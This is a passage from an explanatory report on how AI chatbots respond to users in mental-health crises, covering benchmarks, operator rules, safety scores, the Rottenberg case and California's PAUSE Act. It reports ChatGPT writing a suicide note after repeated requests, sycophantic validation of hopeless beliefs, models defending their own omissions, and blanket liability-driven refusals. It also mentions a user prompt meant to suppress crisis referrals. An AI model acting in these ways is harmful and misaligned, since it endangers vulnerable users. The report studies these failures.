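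The typical failure was vague or incomplete advice, such as a general suggestion to reach out when the clinician had asked for a specific service. In 21% of the failed multi-message conversations, the chatbot had suggested a way to get help earlier but left it out of its final reply. These conversations still count as failures under the scoring rule, although someone who read the number 988 two messages ago may not need to read it again.

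Two other results are more troubling. Average scores on the whole checklist were nearly the same when the user was planning self-harm (70.0%) as when the user was acting on it (71.9%), although a good counsellor would respond very differently in the two cases. The team also showed models their own reply next to one that met an item they had missed, and asked which was better. The models usually chose their own, and about 39% of their explanations for missed resource items were explicit defences of the omission. This may reflect a preference for a familiar style or a real dispute about when crisis resources help. The clinicians themselves had almost no agreement about which replies they would be willing to send.

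Rein and colleagues tested models with only a basic instruction to act as a helpful assistant, without the banners that operators add to their own apps. A banner could supply the crisis line number that a reply leaves out, if it appears. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, is meant to show a 988 banner when someone describes thoughts of self-harm, according to Medical Economics. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), found that the tool's crisis messages appeared unpredictably, and more often when the patient described no specific method than when the patient did. On the Columbia scale, however, having a method in mind indicates more serious suicidal thinking. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, reports that the messages appeared in 4 of 14 vignettes.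 Fourteen vignettes are too few for a reliable rate, but a safeguard that is less likely to work in more serious cases needs fixing whatever the rate.

A filter can also remove the entire reply, leaving the user with no crisis line number, advice or explanation. In the DistressBench tests, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in up to 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% for attempts at conversations with escalating agitation, but 0.8% for those about suicide planning. The next version, Fable 5.1, returned an empty reply in 1.7% of attempts.

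Chatbots have become better at responding to users who are open about the danger. Axios reports that Transluce, an AI research organisation, ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations and found newer models better at identifying suicide risk. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* reports the greatest improvement in clear, direct crises, where chatbots such as ChatGPT now point users more consistently to friends, family or outside support. Complete crisis responses are still uncommon in some tests. In *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026), which used cases involving older people, ChatGPT gave one in 12 of 30 replies, Gemini in 8 and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 4.

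### Whether people follow a referral

All of these tests measure what the chatbot writes, not whether the user then contacts anyone or whether that contact helps. According to Voss, Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, a non-profit that offers support by text message, has said it is uncertain who follows through on a referral and whether the handover works.

The crisis line also has to help the people who call it. According to an Associated Press report that Fortune carried in April 2026, the suicide rate among young adults fell 11% over two and a half years of 988. That is encouraging, but many other things changed in those years, and a national rate can't show what happened to the people who called. Better evidence is hard to collect because researchers can't ethically deny suicidal people a crisis line for comparison, and even a large group of callers would include few suicides. Callers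 have also chosen to call, so a benefit to them might not extend to someone a chatbot has urged to call.

The most detailed figures on making contact come from a trial of Sona, a mental health chatbot backed by a team of clinicians who phoned users instead of waiting for them to call. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026), which has company-affiliated authors, describes the trial. Adults recruited online filled in a depression questionnaire, and any sign of suicidal thoughts triggered an alert. The user saw crisis numbers and a message saying that someone would be in touch, and a clinician phoned about eleven minutes later on average. In the first phase, clinicians reached only 25 of 81 people (31%). In the second, the team also monitored conversations, extended its hours and added text messages, and it reached 73 of 172 (42%).

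These conditions were far better than any general-purpose chatbot can offer. The participants had joined a study, given their phone numbers and read a warning that someone might call, yet most never answered. In the first phase, the team emailed crisis resources to the 56 people it couldn't reach by phone, and two acknowledged receiving them. But 48 of the 56 later had at least one more conversation with the chatbot.

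Of the people the clinicians reached, 72% in the first phase and 60% in the second already had professional help. Advising them to see a therapist adds little unless it helps them tell the therapist something they have been hiding.

Chatbots sometimes give the wrong crisis numbers. Scienceline reports that 23 of the 29 chatbots in Pichowicz and colleagues' test suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave another country's numbers. PsyPost noted that in the 2025 RAND study of suicide questions, ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated American hotline number instead of 988. A dead or foreign number is more than an inconvenience for someone who has spent an hour working up the courage to call. Operators can largely fix this by maintaining a directory of crisis lines and using the user's approximate location, although users who hide their location will still need to choose a country.

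People who have the right number may still hesitate to call. Calling 988 is free, but an ambulance or a night in hospital may not be. People may also fear that a call will bring police to the door. A chatbot could address these worries by explaining what usually happens on a crisis call and when a centre involves emergency services. For some people, a text line or a friend who can come over is a more realistic first step.

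A user who sees the same referral banner after every sad remark soon learns to scroll past it and may conclude that the chatbot has stopped listening. But if the chatbot mentions 988 only once, early in a long conversation, the user may not have the number when the danger increases. Changing the referral makes more sense than repeating it. If the user didn't call, the chatbot can ask what got in the way and suggest someone else to contact.

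### The death of Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg's case shows how a chatbot can recommend help without anyone else knowing. When her mental health worsened in the autumn of 2024, she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a local therapist. But she told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. NPR reviewed the exchanges, which ran to nearly 1,800 pages. She died by suicide in early February 2025.

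Rottenberg used ChatGPT for recipes and cover letters, but she had also given it a popular prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist named Harry. According to WKBW, a television station in Buffalo, the prompt told the chatbot not to refer her to professionals or outside resources and to keep everything private. ChatGPT referred her anyway when she wrote that she was having suicidal thoughts. It praised her courage and produced a long plan that advised her to talk to a therapist, list trusted friends as emergency contacts and call 988. It is unclear whether she called. ChatGPT later refused twice to write her suicide note, then wrote it the third time she asked.

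That plan would have passed a test that only counted referrals. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore, probably because so much of it came as bullet points. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a non-profit for people with suicidal thoughts, read the log for NPR and said the more basic omission was that ChatGPT never explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell the therapist she already had, or questioned the shame evident in her messages. It could have told her that many people in her position had eventually found someone to confide in, and helped her work out what to say.

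Reiley also believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people, and that without it those close to her would have seen more of her distress. She may be right, but one case can't show that. Without the chatbot, Rottenberg might have told a friend, or she might have told nobody and left no record.

### Alerting others without consent

Crisis Now recounts an opinion article in which Reiley asked whether ChatGPT should have been programmed to report the danger to someone who could have intervened. One reason to do so is that shame and exhaustion may leave a suicidal person unable to ask for help. A parent or flatmate can also sit with them through the night, which a phone line cannot do. Clinicians already accept a similar duty. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician and co-author of the RAND study, told The Standard that doctors have a responsibility when they believe a patient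 is at high risk of suicide. It seems odd that a company could read the same words and only display a crisis line's number.

But a clinician who breaks confidence has usually assessed the person first, whereas a chatbot has only the text of a conversation. In the second phase of the Sona trial, clinicians completed 71 assessments of people who had triggered alerts. In 30, the person reported no recent suicidal thoughts and no past attempt. In another 40, the person reported one or the other but was not having suicidal thoughts at that moment. Clinicians found current suicidal thoughts in only one assessment. If the operator had messaged a relative after every alert, nearly all of those messages would have concerned people in no immediate danger, and some would have revealed a history the person had chosen not to share.

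A message can also reach the wrong person. One of Brewster and colleagues' test cases was a teenager disclosing a sexual assault. If such a teenager also mentions suicide and the attacker lives in the same house, an automatic alert to the parents' phone could make things much worse. The same is true for a young person distressed about parents who reject their sexuality, or an adult whose emergency contact is a controlling partner. A human reviewer can catch some of these cases, but only if the user has mentioned the problem in the messages the reviewer reads.

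The strongest objection to alerts is that they may stop people from disclosing anything. KFF's survey showed that privacy is part of the appeal of chatbots, and some people would write less honestly if they knew a parent might hear about it. The chatbot would then have no chance to refer them at all. This effect is hard to measure because the logs don't show what people chose not to disclose.

Interviews with seven Sona participants were more encouraging. They appreciated hearing from a human clinician, and one said it was reassuring to know that a person was there. But the contact also surprised them, even when they remembered the warning in the app. One wanted a separate page at sign-up with a plain warning that someone might call, and another was uneasy about giving emergency contacts to a stranger on the phone. All seven had answered a call or message and then agreed to an interview,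 so they were probably more receptive than the many who never replied.

Trusted Contact avoids much of the conflict by asking for permission in advance. A user chooses someone safe while they are well, and OpenAI limits what that person learns. However, the people who most need a contact may never name one. Wilcox called the feature a small step in the right direction, but pointed out that a user can open another account and that someone whose chosen contact declines the invitation may feel worse. Rottenberg had told her chatbot to keep everything private, so she might well have left the setting empty.

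For adults, consent in advance seems better than a general power to alert relatives, because few alerts involve immediate danger and it is important that people keep talking. The case for overriding a refusal is much stronger when someone has described a plan and intends to carry it out soon. Even then, a trained person should make the decision and try less intrusive options first.

The Sona team followed that order in its one acute case. A participant who had ignored earlier calls, emails and texts replied by text a month later, disclosing current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans but declining to make a safety plan. The clinician sent crisis resources, tried and failed to reach the participant's emergency contact, then asked the county's mental health crisis service for a welfare check. The service arranged for local police to visit. The participant told the police there was no suicidal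 intent, received information about local services and was not hospitalized, and the crisis service followed up. This response depended on a clinician who could judge the risk, and on a phone number and an emergency contact the participant had given when joining.

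## Redirection and supportive conversation

Conversations often continue after a referral. Most of the Sona users whom clinicians couldn't reach by phone in the first phase later went back to the chatbot. For someone in that position, the chatbot's next message may be the only response to their distress that night.

Redirection withholds part of an answer without ending the conversation. Suppose the student revising at one in the morning scrolls past the crisis number and asks for information that could help them hurt themselves. In a flat refusal, the chatbot would say only that it can't help. With referral alone, it would also give the number of the crisis line, 988. A chatbot that redirects also withholds the information and may repeat the number, but it then asks what has made tonight so bad, suggests getting away from the desk, and offers to help word a message to the flatmate. OpenAI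 calls its general version of this "safe completion", in which the model refuses the unsafe parts of a request and responds cautiously to the rest.

Therapy is a larger undertaking than redirection. A therapist assesses the person, chooses a treatment, sees them again the next week and owes them a duty of care. A chatbot's redirection is meant to help someone get through the next few hours and move toward contact with another person. Some methods overlap. ChatGPT sometimes offers grounding exercises, in which an anxious person names things they can see, touch and hear, and therapists teach similar skills for tolerating distress.

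### What the operators' rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's published rulebook for its models, sets rules on distress at two levels of authority. At the root level, which neither app developers nor users can override, the model must not encourage or enable self-harm. It should also convey that people and resources can help, and advise getting immediate help if danger is imminent. At the user level, whose defaults developers and users can change, the model should acknowledge the person's feelings and explore what they are going through. It should not diagnose, recommend a specific treatment, give unrealistic reassurance, change the subject, or end the conversation.

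These levels are relevant to cases like Sophie Rottenberg's. Under the October 2025 rules, which OpenAI published after her death, a prompt like her "Harry" prompt could change the chatbot's manner but should not stop it from mentioning help.

OpenAI illustrates the rules with sample replies, some marked as violations. In one sample, a user writes that they might kill themselves. OpenAI rejects a reply that only disclaims being a therapist and gives a crisis number, as well as replies that offer cheerful reassurance or change the subject. In another sample, a user mentions losing a job and then asks where to buy something that could be used for self-harm. OpenAI rejects a reply that expresses sympathy and then answers the question, because sympathy doesn't make the information safer.

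Neither of the two approved replies for users who openly mention suicide asks whether the person has a plan or is safe now. Saltz and Leibowicz describe QPR (question, persuade, refer), a method that crisis lines use and ordinary people can learn. It starts with those questions. Without the answers, the chatbot has to assume an average level of danger, which may be far too high or far too low for that user.

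The rules also cover delusions and mania, where the request may look harmless. If a user believes that newsreaders can read their thoughts but seems untroubled, the approved reply gently asks about times when the pattern did not hold. If the user is distressed and wants help explaining why the newsreaders are targeting them, the model should not supply reasons and should instead suggest talking to a clinician or someone they trust. In a third sample, a user who has not slept for two nights and feels close to universal truths asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply encourages rest and gives no flight information. If that user were merely excited about a holiday, they would get no help with an ordinary task and would probably find the reply patronising.

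In its protocol on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic similarly says it does not intend Claude to provide diagnoses, therapy or treatment recommendations. In a December 2025 post on wellbeing, the company says it wants Claude to respond with empathy and be honest about its limitations as an AI. Half of that post covers sycophancy, the tendency of some models to tell users what they want to hear, so Anthropic treats it as a safety problem alongside self-harm.

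Google's published rule allows less conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz, who compared the companies' policies as of February 2026, report that Google lists self-harm under dangerous activities. They say that when Google's system judges that a prompt is very likely about suicide or self-harm, Gemini shows crisis resources and doesn't continue the conversation. But a few months later, testers in Singapore held 20-turn conversations about suicide with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so this summary may not describe every case.

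Other companies had published less. Meta gave developers who build on its Llama models a filter with a category for suicide and self-harm, and let them decide whether to switch it on. Saltz and Leibowicz could find no public policy on the subject from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The three largest operators agree that chatbots should withhold dangerous information and encourage people to seek help. They differ mainly over how long the chatbot should go on talking.

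### Training and routing

To get its model to follow its rules, OpenAI starts with the written guides it used for its prevalence estimates, which also describe ideal and undesired replies. The company has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. OpenAI reports that more than 170 of them helped with the October 2025 update by writing ideal responses, analysing the model's replies, rating their safety or giving general advice. OpenAI then trained the model further and measured whether unsafe replies became rarer.

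One sample reply in that post shows the strengths and limits of the result. After many messages, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model states plainly that no aircraft can do that, acknowledges the fear, offers a grounding exercise, suggests a clinician or a trusted friend, and asks which part feels most frightening. It contradicts the belief without mocking the person, which is difficult. But the reply is long, with a numbered list, two sets of bullet points and several headings. Rottenberg's mother blamed that format for making ChatGPT's advice easy to ignore.

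Operators can also change which model answers. In September 2025, Axios reported that OpenAI was beginning to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before replying, which takes longer but means they can check a request against their rules. OpenAI said these models applied safety guidelines more consistently. Routing depends on first detecting the distress, so it doesn't help distressed users whose messages look ordinary.

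### What OpenAI's scores measure

The October 2025 update produced large gains on OpenAI's own tests. Each automated score in the table is based on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, with the new default GPT-5 model compared to the August version. The last column comes from a separate exercise in which clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o.

| Kind of conversation | August model, automated score | October model, automated score | Reduction in undesired replies, judged by clinicians |
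|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI decided what counted as compliance, and language models graded the replies automatically. The company's blog post describes the scores as compliance with "desired behavior". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical supplement published the same day, gives matching figures for psychosis and mania and for emotional reliance, but there they measure whether the reply avoided content that OpenAI's policies disallow. These standards differ because a chatbot that wrote only "I can't help with that" could pass the second, having produced no disallowed content, while breaking OpenAI's rule against quitting the conversation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, makes a similar complaint about the company's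 later mental health scores, which measure only whether the model violated policy.

The low starting scores also need careful interpretation, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Almost any other model would do better on cases chosen this way, which may explain part of the jump from 27% to 92%. But selection can't explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI also estimated that non-compliant replies in real traffic fell by 65% for suicide and self-harm, 65% for severe symptoms and about 80% for emotional reliance.

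On the automated test for severe symptoms, failures fell from 73% of replies to 8%, a reduction of nearly 90%, but clinicians saw a smaller change, with 39% fewer undesired replies. The two comparisons used different older models, so the reductions need not match. Still, the clinicians' figure is the better guide to whether a professional would approve of the replies, and it suggests that many fell short.

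The clinicians rated more than 1,800 replies, and any two of them agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who each rejected half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. So the clinicians shared a standard, but any two of them still disagreed on roughly one reply in four. A score of 91% against a single written guide therefore can't mean that 91% of the replies would satisfy any given psychiatrist.

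OpenAI's progress since then has been uneven. In November 2025, it reported that GPT-5.1 Instant, a faster model without extended reasoning, did slightly worse on mental health than the October model, though better than the August one. It then introduced a harder test, in which simulated users adapt to the chatbot's replies and try to draw out bad ones over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) give the share of replies that did not violate policy. Models labeled "Thinking" are the reasoning models.

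| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

These figures only partly support routing distressed users to reasoning models. GPT-5.2 Instant outscored its reasoning counterpart in every column. Among the newest models in the table, the reasoning model scored clearly higher on self-harm, the most dangerous category, and slightly lower on mental health. The results come from two documents published two months apart, so small differences may mean nothing.

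The scores measure individual replies, so even a model that scores above 90% can commit a violation in many long conversations. If GPT-5.5 Instant's failures on self-harm were independent of one another, about 84% of 20-reply conversations with these hostile simulated users would contain at least one violation. Failures probably cluster in particular conversations, which would lower that share. OpenAI found no increase in undesirable replies when it tried GPT-5.5 Instant with real users.

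In August 2026, OpenAI published results from a different test, which used difficult prompts taken from real use. GPT-5.5 Instant's self-harm score rose from 84.4% at launch to 93.7% after a June update, close to the newer GPT-5.6 Sol's 93.4%. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across documents. For example, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 88.4% on the self-harm prompts in the May document and 84.6% in the August one, a gap as large as some of the differences between models. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra performed as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations.

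Tests built from difficult cases overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use, so OpenAI also estimated failure rates for GPT-5.4 Thinking on typical traffic. It took real conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. About 99.997% of replies complied with the self-harm policy before any additional safeguards, which leaves roughly 3 violations per 100,000 replies. The failure rate in conversations about suicide is more useful to know, and it could be much higher because such conversations are rare. OpenAI had earlier estimated that 50 in every 100,000 messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If all the violations were replies to such messages, about 6% of those replies would break the policy. This figure is rough because the two estimates come from different models and dates.

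### Outside tests of the replies

Independent tests matter a great deal because OpenAI chose the cases, wrote the standard and built the graders. In the RAND study, McBain and colleagues scored whether chatbots answered suicide questions directly and whether that matched clinicians' risk ratings. The chatbots were mostly consistent on questions of very low and very high risk. Saltz and Leibowicz recount that elsewhere, ChatGPT and Claude tended to answer questions about lethality directly, even though ChatGPT declined some harmless questions.

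Because the RAND scoring measures directness, it would treat a chatbot that declines a dangerous question and leaves the user with nothing the same as one that declines and then has a useful conversation. Santos and colleagues (2025), whose work Saltz and Leibowicz also describe, assessed more of the reply. Four licensed mental health professionals defined five things a chatbot should do in a crisis: acknowledge the risk explicitly, express concern, encourage the person to seek help, name a specific resource, and invite them to keep talking. The team applied the list to Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok 3 and Llama. The models showed many of these behaviours, but few consistently gave practical support or kept the conversation open.

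Judd and colleagues (2025) used the same list to study one openly available model, OLMo-2-32b, in longer exchanges. As the user gave more signs of suicidal risk, the model became less likely to invite further conversation, which is the opposite of what a counsellor would do. They suspect that other models behave similarly, but they showed this only for OLMo-2-32b, and a small open model is weak evidence of how ChatGPT or Claude behaves in late 2026.

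Tests of 2026 models suggest that the problem has shifted from withdrawal to poor judgment about what a particular person needs. Models scored almost the same on DistressBench for planning self-harm and for acting on it, which suggests that they were giving one general-purpose crisis reply. In the Singapore comparison, Grok 4.3 recognized risk well but still gave harmful replies. Claude kept to its crisis response in Common Sense Media's March 2026 test, where users could also call or text 988 from within the app. That review looked closely at a single product, so it can't show whether Claude's consistency is typical.

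### The argument against avoiding people in crisis

Some researchers think operators have been too cautious with the people who need help most. In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that some major chatbots respond to crises in ways that protect the developer from liability. These chatbots readily help with a question about feeling less sad, but give a blanket refusal or a standard hotline message once the user mentions wanting to die.

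The argument begins with people who have no good alternative at that moment. A refusal gives them no help, and a hotline message may give them little more if they cannot afford the care it leads to or have had a bad experience with that care. A teenager disclosing distress for the first time may take the stock message as a rejection and wait longer to tell anyone else. Kaveladze and colleagues argue that such responses, repeated across millions of users, could do more damage to public mental health than the occasional bad reply that avoidance prevents.

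They propose the community helper as a better model. This is a teacher, religious leader or peer who has learned to recognise a crisis, calm the person down and connect them to support. A chatbot in this role would ask directly about the level of danger and match its response to the answer. It would keep talking while it made a referral, and look for a next step the person could take, such as a local support group, a telehealth appointment or help with housing. It could let the user rehearse a call to a crisis line. If the user were willing, it could help them write a safety plan, a short document listing their warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make their surroundings safer. It would also tell the user that trained people are more reliable.

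Much of this is persuasive, and McBain and colleagues made a related point in the RAND study, describing automatic "hard stops" as a possible missed opportunity. The least supported claim is that avoidance does more harm than engagement across the whole population. Showing this would require comparing what happens to people who receive each kind of reply, and Kaveladze and colleagues offer no such comparison. Their evidence on community helpers concerns humans, who can notice that someone is drunk or has stopped answering, and can walk them to a clinic. Several authors also have relevant interests. Seven of the 14 worked at Microsoft, which sells a chatbot, for at least part of the project, and two work for LivingWorks, which trains people in suicide prevention.

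The criticism applies to some products more than others. OpenAI's rules already tell the model not to quit the conversation, while Google's approach, as of February 2026, was the closest to what Kaveladze and colleagues describe. Kaveladze and colleagues limit their proposal to adults and older adolescents, and they want the chatbot to recommend emergency care when someone needs it, even if the user objects. They also admit that some situations have no graceful answer. For example, if a chatbot has spent months playing a young person's zany alien friend, abruptly becoming a sober helper could be jarring, but giving crisis advice in character could be jarring too.

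### When support becomes agreement

A chatbot that keeps talking can do harm that a refusal cannot, by agreeing with the user that things are hopeless. Training on human ratings encourages this agreement, which may make a person in despair feel understood at last.

Good therapists also begin by taking the person's pain seriously, but they then help the person examine the beliefs behind it. Saltz and Leibowicz give the example of a patient who feels like a burden to others. A skilled clinician accepts that the feeling is real, then suggests they look together at the evidence for it. A sycophantic chatbot only validates the feeling. If the student writes that everyone would be better off without them, a reply that praises their honesty and says the feeling makes complete sense sounds supportive but leaves the most dangerous belief in the conversation unchallenged.

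It is hard to establish how often this happens. In a 2025 analysis of real conversations, Anthropic found that Claude resisted what the user wanted in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling chats, usually for safety reasons, such as declining to give dangerous weight-loss advice. That rate could mean that most people ask for reasonable things, or that Claude let too much pass. The Decoder describes a later Anthropic study of conversations that might distort a user's judgment. In its example, someone going through a difficult patch asks whether their partner is manipulative, and the chatbot says yes without asking anything further. If it also drafts an angry message and the user sends it word for word, they may have done something they would not have done alone. Anthropic found that severe cases were rare, but on a service with many millions of conversations they still affect many people.

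Training can reduce sycophancy. After adding training data on relationship advice, Anthropic measured half as much sycophancy in that area from Claude Opus 4.7 as from Opus 4.6, and the improvement extended to other subjects. The remaining rate may still be too high, but the wider improvement is encouraging because developers can't write examples for every problem a user might bring.

Reliance on a chatbot is a slower problem, since a user can receive sensible replies every night for a year and still end up with fewer friends. In OpenAI's sample reply to someone who prefers talking to AI, the chatbot thanks the user, says it is there to add to what people offer, not replace them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. OpenAI applies stricter rules to teenagers, and its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17. By September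 2026 the company was training its models not to take part in romantic roleplay with these users or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships.

Advice to operators differs on whether a chatbot should encourage a distressed user to keep talking to it. Santos and colleagues counted an invitation to continue the conversation as good practice in a crisis. In its November 2025 review, Common Sense Media criticised follow-up questions, personalisation and constant validation for keeping teenagers talking to a chatbot when they should be talking to a person. It rated the risk of using leading chatbots for teenage mental health support as unacceptable, partly because a chatbot that is good at homework can seem more competent about mental health than it is.

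Both concerns are reasonable, and the choice of question can partly reconcile them. "Do you want to tell me more?" invites the student to keep talking to the chatbot. "What would you want your sister to know about this week?" does too, but it also prepares the student to talk to someone else. Holding the student's attention is probably worth some risk of reliance when they are in danger at one in the morning and nobody else is awake, but probably not when they have brought the same complaint forty nights in a row.

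### What happens to users

Fewer studies have looked at whether people feel better afterwards, and they mostly concern mild or moderate symptoms. *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a guide for clinicians, reports short-term improvements in anxiety and depression in some studies, with the most robust benefits after eight weeks. In one meta-analysis, which pooled earlier trials, the benefit had largely faded at a three-month follow-up. Many of the trials compared the chatbot with a waiting list or an information leaflet, so they can show that it helps more than minimal or no support, but not that it comes close to a therapist.

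The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for treatment. In 2025 they reported on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, of whom 106 used Therabot for four weeks while the rest were on a waiting list. Among Therabot users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average, more than in the waiting group. But the team had spent years developing Therabot and monitored its conversations during the trial. A person who opens ChatGPT to talk about a breakup is using a chatbot that wasn't developed for treatment, without a research team monitoring the conversation, so the trial is only limited evidence that general-purpose chatbots can help.

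A larger trial did use ChatGPT, but to study loneliness and dependence rather than to treat anyone. In 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use it every day for four weeks, assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with it each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the study. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

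Users are mostly positive about chatbot support. Kaveladze and colleagues cite a survey, conducted by ten of the same researchers, of US adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Most respondents wanted as much help as possible, including referrals, and worried less about harm. In other research they cite, users described chatbots as accessible, affordable, private and comforting. These findings are good reasons to take the demand seriously, but they are weaker evidence of benefit, because people who found a chatbot useless or harmful may have stopped using it, and users may well call a chatbot comforting when it has simply agreed with them at length.

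Conversation logs have a similar limitation. In its 2025 analysis, Anthropic found that users' language usually became more positive over the course of a coaching, counselling or companionship chat, and took this as a sign that Claude was not reinforcing negative patterns. That may well be right, but a person's tone at the end of a chat doesn't show how they felt later, and flattery would improve the tone too.

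None of this evidence establishes that a chatbot is safe for someone in crisis. Average symptoms can improve in a trial even if the chatbot responds badly to the one suicidal participant, and most trials are far too small to detect rare serious harm. If none of a trial's 106 participants suffered serious harm, the true rate could still be close to 3%. The guide for clinicians therefore recommends chatbots only as an addition to care, for low-risk tasks such as tracking symptoms or practising skills between appointments, and advises against relying on them for patients with active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or severe substance use. Clinicians can give that advice only to patients who mention using a chatbot, and many young users don't tell anyone about it.

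## Pausing or ending the conversation

Redirection requires the chatbot to keep replying. Some bereaved families, crisis counsellors and lawmakers think it should stop after a certain point, because they know of conversations that went on for hours or months while the user moved closer to suicide.

### Four measures that people call a shutdown

A chatbot can refuse to discuss one topic. An operator can also pause all replies, end a chat, or shut people out by closing an account or barring a group of users such as children. These measures would have very different effects on a student revising at one in the morning.

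| Measure | What the student could still do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a topic | Talk about anything else in the same chat | When the student changes the subject |
| Pausing replies | Read the crisis information on the screen | When a timer runs out or a person has reviewed the chat |
| Ending a chat | Open a new chat, if the operator allows it | Never, for that chat |
| Closing an account or barring a group | Try another account or another company's chatbot | When the operator reverses it, or the user no longer belongs to the group |

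Some rules stop conversations regardless of what the user has written. In late 2025, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed child-protection bills in September 2026 that included limits on chatbot sessions. Rules like these may reduce reliance on chatbots, but a teenager can have a crisis well before reaching any time limit.

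Closing an account is the most severe measure, and users can get around it. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using its services for suicide or self-harm, and the company may warn violators or restrict or close their accounts. *Companion chatbots* (2026), a legislative analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that OpenAI banned a user's account over posts about gun violence but did not alert Canadian police. Eight months later, in February 2026, the user, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had opened another account. That case involved violence against others, but a suicidal user could return in the same way.

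### California's PAUSE Act

In February 2026, California Assembly member Gail Pellerin introduced AB 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act, which would have made operators pause some conversations about suicide. Katrina Baker, who drafted it, works in technology and has volunteered for five years as a 988 counsellor in memory of her father, who died by suicide. Her crisis centre, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, sponsored the bill.

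The first version required a pause of 20 minutes, as the struck-out text in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, shows. In April, Pellerin replaced the timer with a human review. The amended bill set out four steps:

1. The operator's monitoring system detects a "credible crisis expression". This is a statement that reasonably indicates intent or desire to harm oneself or others, judged from its context and not from keywords alone.
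2. The chatbot immediately displays a warning that acknowledges the user's distress, encourages them to seek human support and shows how to call, text or chat with 988. The warning also explains that a second such statement within 72 hours will stop the replies.
3. If the system detects a second statement in that time, all replies stop. A similar message explains that the pause is meant to interrupt rumination, which is going over the same painful thoughts again and again, and that it will last until a person has reviewed the chat.
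4. A human moderator reads the statement in context, chooses a course of action under the operator's published policy, and records the reasons. The moderator might lift the pause, suspend or cancel the account, or notify the user's contacts or the authorities.

The bill would have barred the operator from describing the pause as a punishment or giving the user any assessment of their risk. From 2028 the operator would also have had to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, and users could have sued under SB 243, California's existing companion chatbot law. The bill covered companion chatbots, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini can fit that definition.

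Under these rules, the student's remark about not wanting to wake up might not have counted, because a passive wish to be dead is not clearly an intent or desire to harm oneself. If the chatbot then asked directly whether the student was thinking about suicide, as crisis counsellors are taught to do, an honest yes could trigger the warning. If the student explained further ten minutes later, the chatbot could stop replying just as the student had begun to talk. Or the student might read the warning and decide not to mention suicide again for three days.

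Three Assembly committees approved the bill by votes of 14–0, 16–0 and 15–0, according to the California Assembly's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis for members before the floor vote. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Companion Chatbots* (2026), an analysis for the board, which licenses many of the state's therapists, recommended supporting the bill.

The bill then stalled in the Senate. GovBuddy lists three committee hearings in June, the last on June 26, all cancelled at Pellerin's request. On June 29, the chair of the Senate's privacy committee opened what he called its final hearing of the cycle, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026). The committee's *Agenda* (2026) for that day listed 17 bills, but not AB 1988. The legislative session has since ended, and the governor's deadline for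 signing bills passed on September 30, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). AB 1988 almost certainly died in committee, without a Senate vote on the compulsory pause.

### Raine v. OpenAI

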